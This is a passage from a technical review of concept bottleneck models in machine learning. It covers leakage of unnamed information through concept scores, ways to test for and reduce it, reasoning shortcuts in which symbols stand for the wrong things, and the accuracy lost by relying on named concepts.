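The team used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output, to trace concept values back to pixels. On photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. Independently trained models did no better than joint ones, so the pressure to predict the answer can't be the whole cause. CUB's labels are a likely cause, since they are the same for every bird of a species and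 a module can therefore get the leg colour right by recognising the species from its head. The researchers doubted whether existing saliency methods suit concept models. A map that covers the whole bird doesn't prove leakage either, since a module could use the whole bird and still output only the wing pattern.

They suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended, because it doesn't reward the module for encoding the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that information can leak even without that reward. They trained a perception module on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to recognize two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they froze the module and trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The images in this second task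 included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A predictor given the true values could only guess, with 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

Their explanation is that a score depends on how far an image lies from the module's boundary between yes and no. Images that all count as "no" therefore still get different scores, which reflect how the images vary. The score for "is a 4" was strongly correlated with the main direction of variation in the images (−0.72). An image's position along that direction is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

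Leakage gets worse when a needed concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues made artificial data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two of the concepts were yes, and gave the concept layer only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because when they differ, the answer depends on the missing concept, which is equally likely to be yes or no. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores contained information about the third concept and ranked a case with that concept above a case without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a model given all three concepts mixed them a little, though they were unrelated in the data.

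The team also tried meaningless concepts, each of which divided the images of four digits (0, 1, 6 and 7) along a random boundary. With ten such concepts, a network correctly classified digits as odd or even 83% of the time using the module's scores and 73% using the true yes-or-no values. With 100 concepts, the figures were 92% and 78%. A network that used the pixels directly reached 99%.

By the inequalities above, the 78% isn't evidence of leakage, because the true values of the random concepts carry the information themselves. It is nevertheless often cited as proof that rounded concepts leak. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes the same claim about irrelevant yes-or-no concepts and proposes a hierarchy of supervised concepts as a remedy. The problem for anyone judging a system is a different one: a long enough list of concepts can support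 accurate answers even if their names have nothing to do with the task, so accuracy is no evidence that the names explain anything.

### Tests an evaluator can run

The simplest test compares the system with the best predictor that uses true concept values. If the system is more accurate than that, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the surplus as

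Λ = max(ACC_system − ACC_true concepts, 0)

where ACC is accuracy on the task. They tried it on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts that don't separate all ten. "Tops", for instance, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The true concept values gave 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91%, a surplus of 31 points, and came close to the 93% of a network with no concept layer. Whoever read its concept values would have seen "tops" and had no idea how it could tell a shirt from a pullover.

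The test needs true labels and a good estimate of the ceiling. If the evaluator's own predictor is too simple to make full use of the true concepts, the estimated ceiling will be too low and the system will seem to leak when it doesn't. The size of the surplus also depends on engineering details, so a result for one version of a system may not hold for the next. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial tasks, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy and the predicted ones 95.9%. Restricting the same concept outputs to the range from 0 to 1 lowered the latter figure to 89.5%.

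Information-theoretic scores can detect leakage that doesn't show up as extra accuracy. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much the predicted concepts say about the answer once the true concepts are known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after someone learns the true concepts. To estimate the two terms, an evaluator trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The leakage is the difference between their average losses on new examples. Unlike the one-concept inequalities, this score covers the whole concept layer, so it can detect information spread over several concepts.

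Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the "predicted" concepts. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, worked best. Random forests, another tree method, often gave negative estimates, which must be errors because leakage cannot be negative. They also trained real concept bottleneck models on artificial data and found less leakage when the concept loss had more weight, which matches the theory. They did not test the method on real data, so evaluators can more safely use it to compare two versions of a system than to certify that one has no leakage.

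Neither test works when the concept set is complete. If the true concepts determine the answer, H(Y | C) is zero, so the predicted concepts can't add any information about the answer. A system also can't beat a ceiling of 100%, which Kalampalikis and colleagues measured for the true concepts on CUB, the field's standard dataset. Neither method can therefore reveal leakage about the answer on CUB with all 112 concepts. As the one-concept knee models suggest, an evaluator can instead retrain the system with most of its concepts removed and look for a surplus then. This shows whether the training method encourages leakage, though not how much the full system leaks.

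Another way is to look for particular facts that the concept values shouldn't contain. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) leave some labelled properties out of the concept set. They then measure how much of the uncertainty about those properties disappears when a classifier sees the model's internal concept values as well as the true concepts. In images of a robot arm, where the task was to name an object's shape, the values of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position and 7% of the uncertainty about its vertical position, which had no bearing on the task. For a network trained without concepts, the figures were 35% and 11%, so concept training had reduced the hidden information only modestly. The method finds only what the evaluator thinks to look for,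 but it suits cases where one fact matters most, such as whether a medical model's "bone spur" score reveals which hospital took the x-ray.

An evaluator can check where a module reads a concept by editing the image, as well as by using saliency maps. If painting over the wings leaves the value for "black wings" unchanged, or changing the background alters it, the value depends on something other than the wings. Espinosa Zarlenga cites later work in which Raman and colleagues found that concept values often depend on parts of the image other than the one the concept describes. This dependence is not necessarily a flaw, because context can be a legitimate clue to a half-hidden wing.

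### Removing the reasoner's chance to learn the code

A hidden message has no effect unless the reasoner responds to it. In independent training, the reasoner learns from true concept values, which contain no hidden message. The extra information stays in the module's scores, however, and an engineer who later retrains the reasoner on those scores to gain accuracy will let it learn to use that information. In Havasi and colleagues' tests on CUB, the independently trained model identified 72.8% of the birds, compared with 82.7% for the best joint model.

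Havasi and colleagues wanted to recover those ten points without leakage. Their reasoner accepts only yes-or-no values, called hard concepts (soft concepts are probabilities), and is trained on the true values. They attribute part of the lost accuracy to the usual perception module, which predicts each concept separately and so can't represent the fact that an animal with fur doesn't have scales. Models that use soft concepts can learn to compensate for this, unlike those that use hard concepts. Their module is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the concepts one after another and takes its earlier predictions into account. It draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no values for each image, and the system averages the reasoner's answers for them.

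On CUB this model identified 81.7% of the birds, one percentage point less than the best joint model. It got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of the birds, compared with 68.0% for a hard model that predicted the concepts separately and 47.9% for the best joint model. On hospital records, where the task was to compute a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", it was slightly more accurate than every soft model. Its answers there improved as the researchers corrected its concepts, while the joint models' answers got worse.

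One joint model in the comparison identified 82% of the birds but got all the concepts right for only 0.1% of them. Havasi and colleagues regard such gaps as proof of leakage. But a single wrong value out of 112 counts as failure on the concept measure. The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained with the same nominal concept weight got 3.1% of the values wrong, or three to four per bird, and a linear formula can often give the right species despite a few errors. The gap suggests leakage, but a test of surplus accuracy would be better evidence.

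Part of the recovered accuracy, and so of the near tie with joint training, may come from a reasoner that people can't read. On CUB, Havasi and colleagues gave their hard models a two-layer network as the reasoner and their soft models a linear formula. Kalampalikis and colleagues later ran the autoregressive model in their own set-up and got 67.0% on CUB, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary soft model. It took 14 times as long to train as the soft model, or about five times as long by Havasi and colleagues' figures.

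### Removing the information itself

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never contained a bottleneck. Training rewards the module if a person could recover the concept from the value it outputs, but doesn't penalise it for including other information in that value. In the extreme, one value could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss.

They add the missing penalty, which reduces I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that a concept's internal value Zⱼ holds about the input X beyond the true concept Cⱼ. In practice, training penalises the squared distance between the value and a target, which is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. It also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would blur together the ten numbers of the code in the second decimals. On the logit scale, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99 correspond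 to 2.2 and 4.6, so all ten numbers would have to fit into a range of 2.4.

The table shows how much hidden information about the left-out properties remained, followed by accuracy on the task. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn images of solids in a room, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories. On CUB, the researchers used 12 groups of attributes as concepts and left out the other 15.

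| Penalty | Robot arm | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.1% / 100% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| Weak | 10.7% / 92.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 2.8% / 77.4% |
| Strong | 0.0% / 24.9% | 0.0% / 30.1% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The strong penalty removed all the measured hidden information on the robot arm and the drawn solids, and accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this a defect, since the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. Hard models fell to about the same level (24% and 30%), which suggests that rounding also stops most leakage in practice when there are few concepts, however much could leak in theory. The penalty did much less on CIFAR-10, and the researchers concede that hidden information is still difficult to remove completely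 for varied images. The low figures for CUB may be weak evidence about leakage, because 12 groups of species-wide labels probably leave little uncertainty about the other 15.

The Shapes3D result with a weak penalty shows that the measure can miss hidden information. The values revealed almost nothing about the floor and wall colours, the properties the researchers had left out. Yet the model named every shape correctly, which it couldn't have done from the concepts alone, so the values must still have carried extra information about the shape.

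The penalty barely affected concept accuracy, lowering it on CUB from 96.3% to 95.8% even at full strength. However, an engineer has to choose that strength without labels for the hidden properties. Almudévar and colleagues suggest judging by how closely the internal values resemble the concept labels, because this resemblance tracked the hidden information fairly well in their tests.

A seemingly easier alternative is to train the concept values to be uncorrelated with one another. Mahinpei and colleagues tested one such method, concept whitening, and could still predict each concept from the values meant for others. Correlation measures only straight-line relationships. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square completely.

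### Restricting which concepts can affect which answers

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, every concept can influence every answer, so a score for "shoes" can help to distinguish a shirt from a pullover. Kalampalikis and colleagues have an expert choose which connections to allow and fix all other weights at zero, so that "tops", for example, can affect only T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. On the incomplete clothing set, these restrictions cut accuracy from about 90% to 57%, just below the 60% ceiling. A weaker measure, which lets only one of a group of mutually exclusive concepts score highly, left accuracy about 8 points above the ceiling, with large differences between runs.

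The restrictions also make the reasoning easier to read, since each answer depends on a short list of relevant concepts. On CUB they lowered accuracy by less than three points compared with an ordinary model and somewhat more than doubled the training time. But someone has to know which connections are legitimate, and the method limits hidden information without ruling it out. A score of 0.91 for "tops" could still mean a T-shirt, 0.95 a pullover and 0.99 a shirt, and a linear formula could tell them apart using only permitted connections. The zero surplus was measured on one dataset, where training didn't produce such a code.

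All these remedies remove accuracy that the named concepts can't support, so accuracy falls most where the concept set is least complete. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. The trade-off is simpler for a hand-written rule about pedestrians, because the rule can't learn a code, and if a threshold first turns every score into yes or no, the rule never receives the decimals. A reasoning shortcut is still possible, such as a "red light" value that stands for a pedestrian, and a test of surplus accuracy would not reveal it.

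## Testing whether symbols mean what their names say

In a reasoning shortcut, concept values stand for the wrong things, yet the system's answers can all be right. The risk is greatest when the perception module learns concepts only from correct answers, without concept labels, as in the digit-addition example.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If engineers train the system on street photographs and the correct decision for each, the module could learn to output "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians.

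| In the street | Module's output | Decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | "Pedestrian" | Stop | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | "Red light" | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

All four decisions are correct, so training does not favor a correct module over this one, and a million more photographs would not change that. The mistake appears only when the rule changes. An ambulance in an emergency, for example, may pass a red light if no pedestrians are on the street. If a woman steps onto the road in front of an ambulance that uses this module, the module outputs "red light: yes, pedestrian: no", and the ambulance drives on. At a red light with an empty crossing, the module would report a pedestrian, and the ambulance would wait unnecessarily.

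Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people care only about the decisions and the rule never changes. But then a readable reasoner has little point. An engineer who asks why the car stopped for the woman will read that there was a red light. Formal verification, in which software proves that a system has some stated property, has the same problem. A proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is yes does not show that it stops for pedestrians if the value stands for red lights.

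### Counting the shortcuts in a rule set

Let g be the true concept values of an input, α(g) the values that the module outputs for it, and β the rules that turn concept values into an answer. In the simplest case, where the module always gives the same output for the same true values, α is a reasoning shortcut if

α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

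The number of shortcuts is the number of α that meet the second condition, minus 1 for the correct one. A red light and a pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations of true values. A module could turn each combination into any of four outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible modules. "Neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the module must get it right. The other three all lead to "stop", so the module can turn each of them into any of these three. That leaves 3³ = 27 modules that always lead to the right decision, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One is the swap, and another outputs only "red light" for everything that requires stopping and never outputs "pedestrian".

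In general, M combinations that share an answer multiply the count by M^M, so the count grows very quickly. There would be no shortcuts if every combination had its own answer, but a driving rule has to assign the same action to many different scenes.

Whether a network learns the intended meaning of its symbols depends on the training examples as well as the rules. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) discusses a task with images of the digits 0 to 4 and only four kinds of sum: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1. If it reads the image of a 2 as some digit a, it must read the 3 as 5 − a and the 4 as 6 − a. All three readings must be between 0 and 4, so a can be 2, 3 or 4. Only a = 2 is correct. If a = 3, the network reads 2, 3 and 4 as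 3, 2 and 3, and if a = 4, it reads them as 4, 1 and 2. An extra example such as 2 + 2 = 4 would rule out both mistakes.

A builder can also restrict what the module can learn. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two handwritten bits is a 1. A module that reads both bits at once can learn 15 shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is reading every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. For ordinary digit addition with all pairs of digits in the training data, separate reading removes every shortcut. Marconato and colleagues report a theorem that, for tasks of this kind, low error on the answers guarantees low error on the concepts. The guarantee is weak because, with k images per example, the bound on the concept error shrinks only as the kth root of the answer error. Cutting the error on sums of two digits by a factor of 100 therefore tightens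 the bound on the digit error by a factor of only 10.

Rules of the form "if A, then B" allow another kind of shortcut. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that gets no labelled 6s, only the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated image, and then it learns nothing about 6s. A driving system trained on the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" could satisfy it by never reporting a pedestrian.

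### Symmetries in the rules

Swapping red lights and pedestrians doesn't change the rule's result, because "red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light". Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts in general to such symmetries. They assume the module gives each kind of image its own name, so it can mix up names but can't give two kinds the same name.

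In their first example, images show the digits 0 to 3, and the system is given only the facts that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3 and that the 1 and the 2 do too. Eight assignments of names satisfy both constraints, and seven of them are shortcuts. There are eight because the two pairs of images can be swapped, and so can the digits within each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2.

An obvious test is to swap two names and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a rule set has no shortcuts, every such swap must break a constraint, but a rule set that meets this condition can still have shortcuts. Suppose there are three kinds of image, and the constraints require the second to come one step after the first and the third one step after the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Any swap of two names breaks a constraint, but the network can still read the images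 as 0, 1, 2 or as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1, because the constraints still hold when every name moves one step along the cycle. A rule set can have several solutions even if it has no symmetry that applies to all of them. Nobody has yet found a general condition that guarantees a single solution.

For a particular rule set, however, an engineer can use a solver to search for any assignment other than the intended one before training anything. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every rule set. In practice, the search took about half a second even on tasks with 21 concepts, although the researchers stopped it after 10,000 solutions.

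The same analysis shows that, with k shortcuts and r possible names, a person has to reveal the correct name of at least log_r(k + 1) kinds of image, rounded up, to rule out all the shortcuts. In the example with seven shortcuts and four names, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two labels are necessary, and two are enough. If someone reveals which image is the 0, the 3 follows from the first constraint, and a second label distinguishes the 1 from the 2. For the circle, one label is enough.

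### Concept accuracy beside answer accuracy

Trained systems do fall into these shortcuts. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, trained networks to judge whether small sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits from 1 to 4 were valid. With an earlier method that uses no digit labels, the system judged 76% of the boards correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly, where guessing would give 25%. This fits the symmetry account, because a sudoku is valid if the digits in each row, column and block differ. A valid board therefore stays valid under all 24 ways of consistently renaming the four digits, although only one of them gives every digit its correct name.

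The researchers also used a digit-sum task in which the digits in each training pair were both even or both odd, while each test pair had one of each. The same method read 27% of the digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right. Here the wrong concepts led to wrong answers on new combinations of digits, even though the rule of addition had not changed.

BDD-OIA is the closest thing to a safety test in this literature. Its dashboard-camera images are labelled with the actions open to the driver and with 21 yes-or-no concepts that give the reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues report that systems can choose actions with high accuracy on this dataset while confusing pedestrians with red lights. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that DeepProbLog had an average concept F1 of 0.08 when it learned from the actions alone.

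Takemura and colleagues found at least 10,000 shortcuts for BDD-OIA, the limit of their search. They used a handful of artificial examples in place of the training data, so the full dataset may rule out some of these shortcuts. To remove them all, their repair program had to fix one value for each of the 21 concepts. The rules and examples in this test settled so little that a person had to supply the meaning of every concept.

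### Remedies

The direct remedy is to label concepts as well as answers, but labelling only some of the concepts can help surprisingly little. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared remedies on the digit-sum task with mixed test pairs, using three ways of connecting the network to the rules. The table gives the F1 score for the digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
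| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Label every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Push the network to use all digits equally often | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Make a second network rebuild the image from the concepts | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| All three of these | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Pretrain on one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

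The last two rows start from the same ten labelled images and differ in how they use them. Pretraining affects where the network starts, and later training on sums can undo it. With prototypes, the labelled images stay involved throughout. The network turns every image x into a list of numbers z, and the prototype z_c of a concept c is the average of the lists for its labelled images. The probability of a concept then depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

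p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − z_c′‖²)

The network can change how it classifies an image only by moving that image closer to a different labelled example, which is difficult if the two look nothing alike. The method assumes that images of the same concept end up close together, as handwritten 3s do.

The result on digits is impressive but less stable than the table suggests. When Galván-López and colleagues ran prototypes with the semantic loss themselves, the digit F1 averaged 0.83 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their own method, which also uses prototypes, lists concept assignments that would explain each answer and trains the network towards those that best match the labelled examples. It read 96% of the digits correctly and got 93% of the sums right.

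Having an example of every concept is also important. On a task with three shapes and three colours, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of 0.94 with prototypes. The score fell to 0.65 without examples for one concept and to 0.42 without examples for two.

On driving images, prototypes helped much less. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 BDD-OIA images, and the concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 between runs. The module did merge fewer concepts. Pretraining on the same 126 images gave an F1 of 0.05. In another test, an ordinary network that kept receiving these labels during training got worse at the concepts as the researchers added more images labelled only with actions, so adding such images can evidently strengthen a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that none of the four remedies researchers have tried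 on BDD-OIA, including direct concept labels, prevents its shortcuts.

Direct labels can fail partly because a flexible network may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong. In the worst case, a complete guarantee requires labels for every combination, which means about 2.1 million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts. Labels from another model are easier to get but often wrong, as on the bird photographs.

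Another remedy is to train one module on several tasks that need the same concepts. If the module in the driving task must also give correct decisions under the ambulance's emergency rule, only three of the 26 shortcuts remain. A red light alone is now the only scene that leads to "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency. The three remaining shortcuts only misjudge whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't change the decision under either rule.

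However, the extra task has to rule out the wrong readings that the original task allows. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns from two examples, the sum of a 4 and a 5 and the sum of a 3 and a 2. Sixty ways of reading the four digits give the correct sums. If the network must also determine whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 readings fit. They recommend adding the product instead. This leaves four readings, not just the correct one as they write, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits. The network can still swap the 4 with the 5, the 3 with the 2, or both. Only the correct reading fits all three tasks.

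A builder can sometimes break a symmetry more easily by adding a rule. Suppose the rule is that a traffic light is never red and green at once. A module that labels pedestrians "red light" then violates the rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. This approach requires training images of such scenes, and Marconato and colleagues list no tests of it.

Where shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are in doubt. A method called bears trains an ensemble of networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for solving the task with different concepts. One network may label pedestrians as red lights and another may label red lights as pedestrians, while all of them label green lights the same way. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. According to Marconato and colleagues, this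 makes systems noticeably better at detecting their own shortcuts. They also report that people need to provide fewer labels when they choose which concepts to label using the ensemble's uncertainty instead of an ordinary system's.

A single ordinary network can't easily represent this kind of uncertainty. Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light, and the network gives each concept a probability of 0.5 because its training doesn't determine which name belongs to which. Most systems treat the two concepts as independent, so the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. The ensemble avoids this because each of its members gives "stop" a probability close to 1. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets a similar effect from one network that fills in the concepts step by step. Neither method corrects the concepts, but an ambulance could use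 the uncertainty about "pedestrian" as a reason to stop.

All of this assumes that people wrote the rules. If the system also learns its reasoner, as most concept bottleneck models do, the concepts and the rules can both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Marconato and colleagues warn that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts. Concept labels make the concepts accurate but don't ensure the system learns the right rules.

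### What the labels contribute

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had raised a broader doubt in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but they play no part in the mathematics. The same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep and the next day's work. Replacing the words with random strings would make the diagram harder to read without changing its content. Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, which he thinks is as hard for a node called "tree" as for a neuron in a network. He suggests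 that unlabelled neurons are safer because nobody assumes they know what the neurons mean.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title was too strong. He argued that a method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a deep learning model that needs 5,000, but that if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. He would have said that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

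Wentworth's argument lacked examples of trained systems whose symbols have the wrong names, and the shortcut results provide them. The sudoku network had a correct rule and four well-named symbols, but it read the digits little better than chance. The condition β(α(g)) = β(g) states his complaint precisely, since it describes every way of changing what the symbols stand for without changing an answer.

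But the same mathematics counts against his claim that symbols are no easier to check than neurons. The calculation doesn't use the names, but the rules restrict what the symbols can mean, sometimes to a single possibility, as in full digit addition with separate reading. For a small rule set, a solver can list the possible meanings before training. An engineer also knows in advance what "pedestrian" should mean and can test it on labelled photographs, whereas someone studying a neuron first has to guess what to test for. Byrnes's point about numbers holds up well on the digits, where ten symbols needed ten labelled images.

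It holds up less well in driving. BDD-OIA has only 21 concepts, but 126 labelled images were far too few to ground them. The number of symbols evidently matters less there than how loosely the rules constrain them and how much pedestrians vary in appearance. A builder who wants to rely on a rule about pedestrians therefore has to train and test that concept on labelled pedestrians, including some in front of green lights, rather than leave the module to infer it from when the car should stop.

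## Measuring the cost in accuracy and deciding on a side channel

If the concept layer lacks something the task needs, the system makes avoidable mistakes unless the missing information reaches the reasoner some other way. For example, a car with no concept for fallen trees may fail to avoid one, even if it labels pedestrians well. One way to supply the missing information is a side channel, an extra path deliberately added to carry unnamed numbers from the perception module to the reasoner. Before adding one, a builder needs to know how much accuracy the system loses by relying only on named concepts, and why.

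### Why a concept system loses accuracy

A concept system can be less accurate than an opaque network because its perception module gets concepts wrong, because its reasoner is too simple, or because its concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. This means that once someone knows the true concept values C, the input X says almost nothing more about the answer Y:

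I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

A set is incomplete if this quantity is clearly above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is an animal task that includes reptiles but lacks the concept "scales". Suppose the task is to say whether an animal is a reptile, the concepts are "fur", "tail" and "four legs", and the photographs show equal numbers of lizards and salamanders. Both animals have a tail, four legs and no fur, so the true concept values leave one bit of uncertainty, and a system that uses only those values is right half the time. The photographs show which animals have scales and leave no uncertainty, so the incompleteness is one bit. If the collection also contains as many dogs as lizards, "fur" is enough to tell that every dog is not a reptile. The incompleteness is then two thirds of a bit, and the best accuracy possible from the concepts alone is 67%.

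A simple reasoner can fail even with a complete set of concepts. For example, a linear formula fails when the answer is yes only if exactly one of two concepts is yes. Debot and Marra (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a side channel can raise accuracy in this case by giving the formula combinations of concepts that it can't form itself. A small decision tree that people could read would do just as well.

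*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that help to separate the causes. The team used two datasets, CUB birds and AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and used a full and a shortened list of concepts for each dataset. The strict model in the table has no side channel and passes only yes-or-no values to a linear formula.

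| Correct answers | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear formula given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Strict concept model | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |

With nine animal concepts, the strict model is 24 points less accurate than the opaque network. Using the true concept values gives only 76.2% accuracy, because some kinds of animal have the same values for all nine concepts. Roughly 16 of the 24 points are therefore lost because the concept set is incomplete, and eight because the model gets concept values wrong. The linear formula doesn't add to the gap, since all animals of one kind have the same labels and a linear formula can match each distinct list of values to its animal.

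Given the true values of the 22 bird concepts, the formula identifies far more birds than the opaque network does, so the strict model's 17-point deficit must come mainly from mispredicted concepts. A longer list contains redundant values, which probably let the formula find the right species despite a few errors, but with 22 concepts a single error can lead it to the wrong species.

Small differences in the bird results mean little, because the opaque network's score changes by four points between the two columns even though it uses no concepts. Koh and colleagues' ordinary network also did much better in 2020.

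### How large the gap is

Missing concepts reduce accuracy most in models that limit leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga found on CUB. In the table above, cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22 lowers the strict model's accuracy by 22 points.

The near tie at 112 concepts depends on CUB's species-wide labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) went back to the original labels, which describe each photograph separately and agree with the species-wide labels on only about 82% of the image-concept pairs. When the researchers gave three kinds of predictor the original labels for the 112 concepts, the best identified 37.5% of the birds. This isn't a strict upper limit, because the original labels are noisy and omit shades of colour, but it is far below the 70% or more that concept models commonly reach.

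The researchers then restricted a perception module to small patches of the image, so that it could not use the whole bird to score the wings. A linear formula could identify 43% of the birds from the restricted module's concept scores, compared with 72% for a module that used the whole image. Part of the drop comes from poorer concept recognition, which fell from 96% to 90% accuracy. But much of the accuracy of bird models still seems to come from cues that aren't part of the named concepts. If so, published gaps understate how much accuracy would be lost if the concept scores reflected only the named concepts.

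On larger image sets, the gaps vary widely. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared concept models with an opaque linear classifier that uses an image network's features directly. On 100 categories of ImageNet, the opaque classifier got 91.3% right and the concept model 82.3%. On Places365, which contains 365 kinds of scene, they got 47.3% and 33.6%. Distillation, which trains the concept model to reproduce both the opaque classifier's scores and the correct answers, raised the concept model's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet and 35.4% on Places365. With a stronger image network, the best concept model reached 96.1% on the 100 ImageNet categories, against 96.6% for the opaque classifier.

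On the full ImageNet dataset, Tapli and colleagues list accuracies of 72.0% for a label-free model (whose concepts came from GPT-3), 84.0% for *Language in a Bottle* and 81.6% for their own best model. These models use different image networks, so the differences between them don't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models and post-hoc models, which add concepts to an already trained network, still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in tests by the concept models' own developers.

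A small gap can also be misleading. Many recent models compute the concept values from the image features h with one linear formula, W_c, and the answer from the concept values with another, W_f. Together these are a single linear formula:

W_f (W_c h) = (W_f W_c) h = W h

With enough concepts, W can be almost any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings or terms from Roman law, linear models still got more than 85% right on the 100 categories. Adding a non-linear step to the concept module made the names matter, and random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers want their distilled models tested for leakage, so the 96.1% doesn't establish that the named concepts are sufficient.

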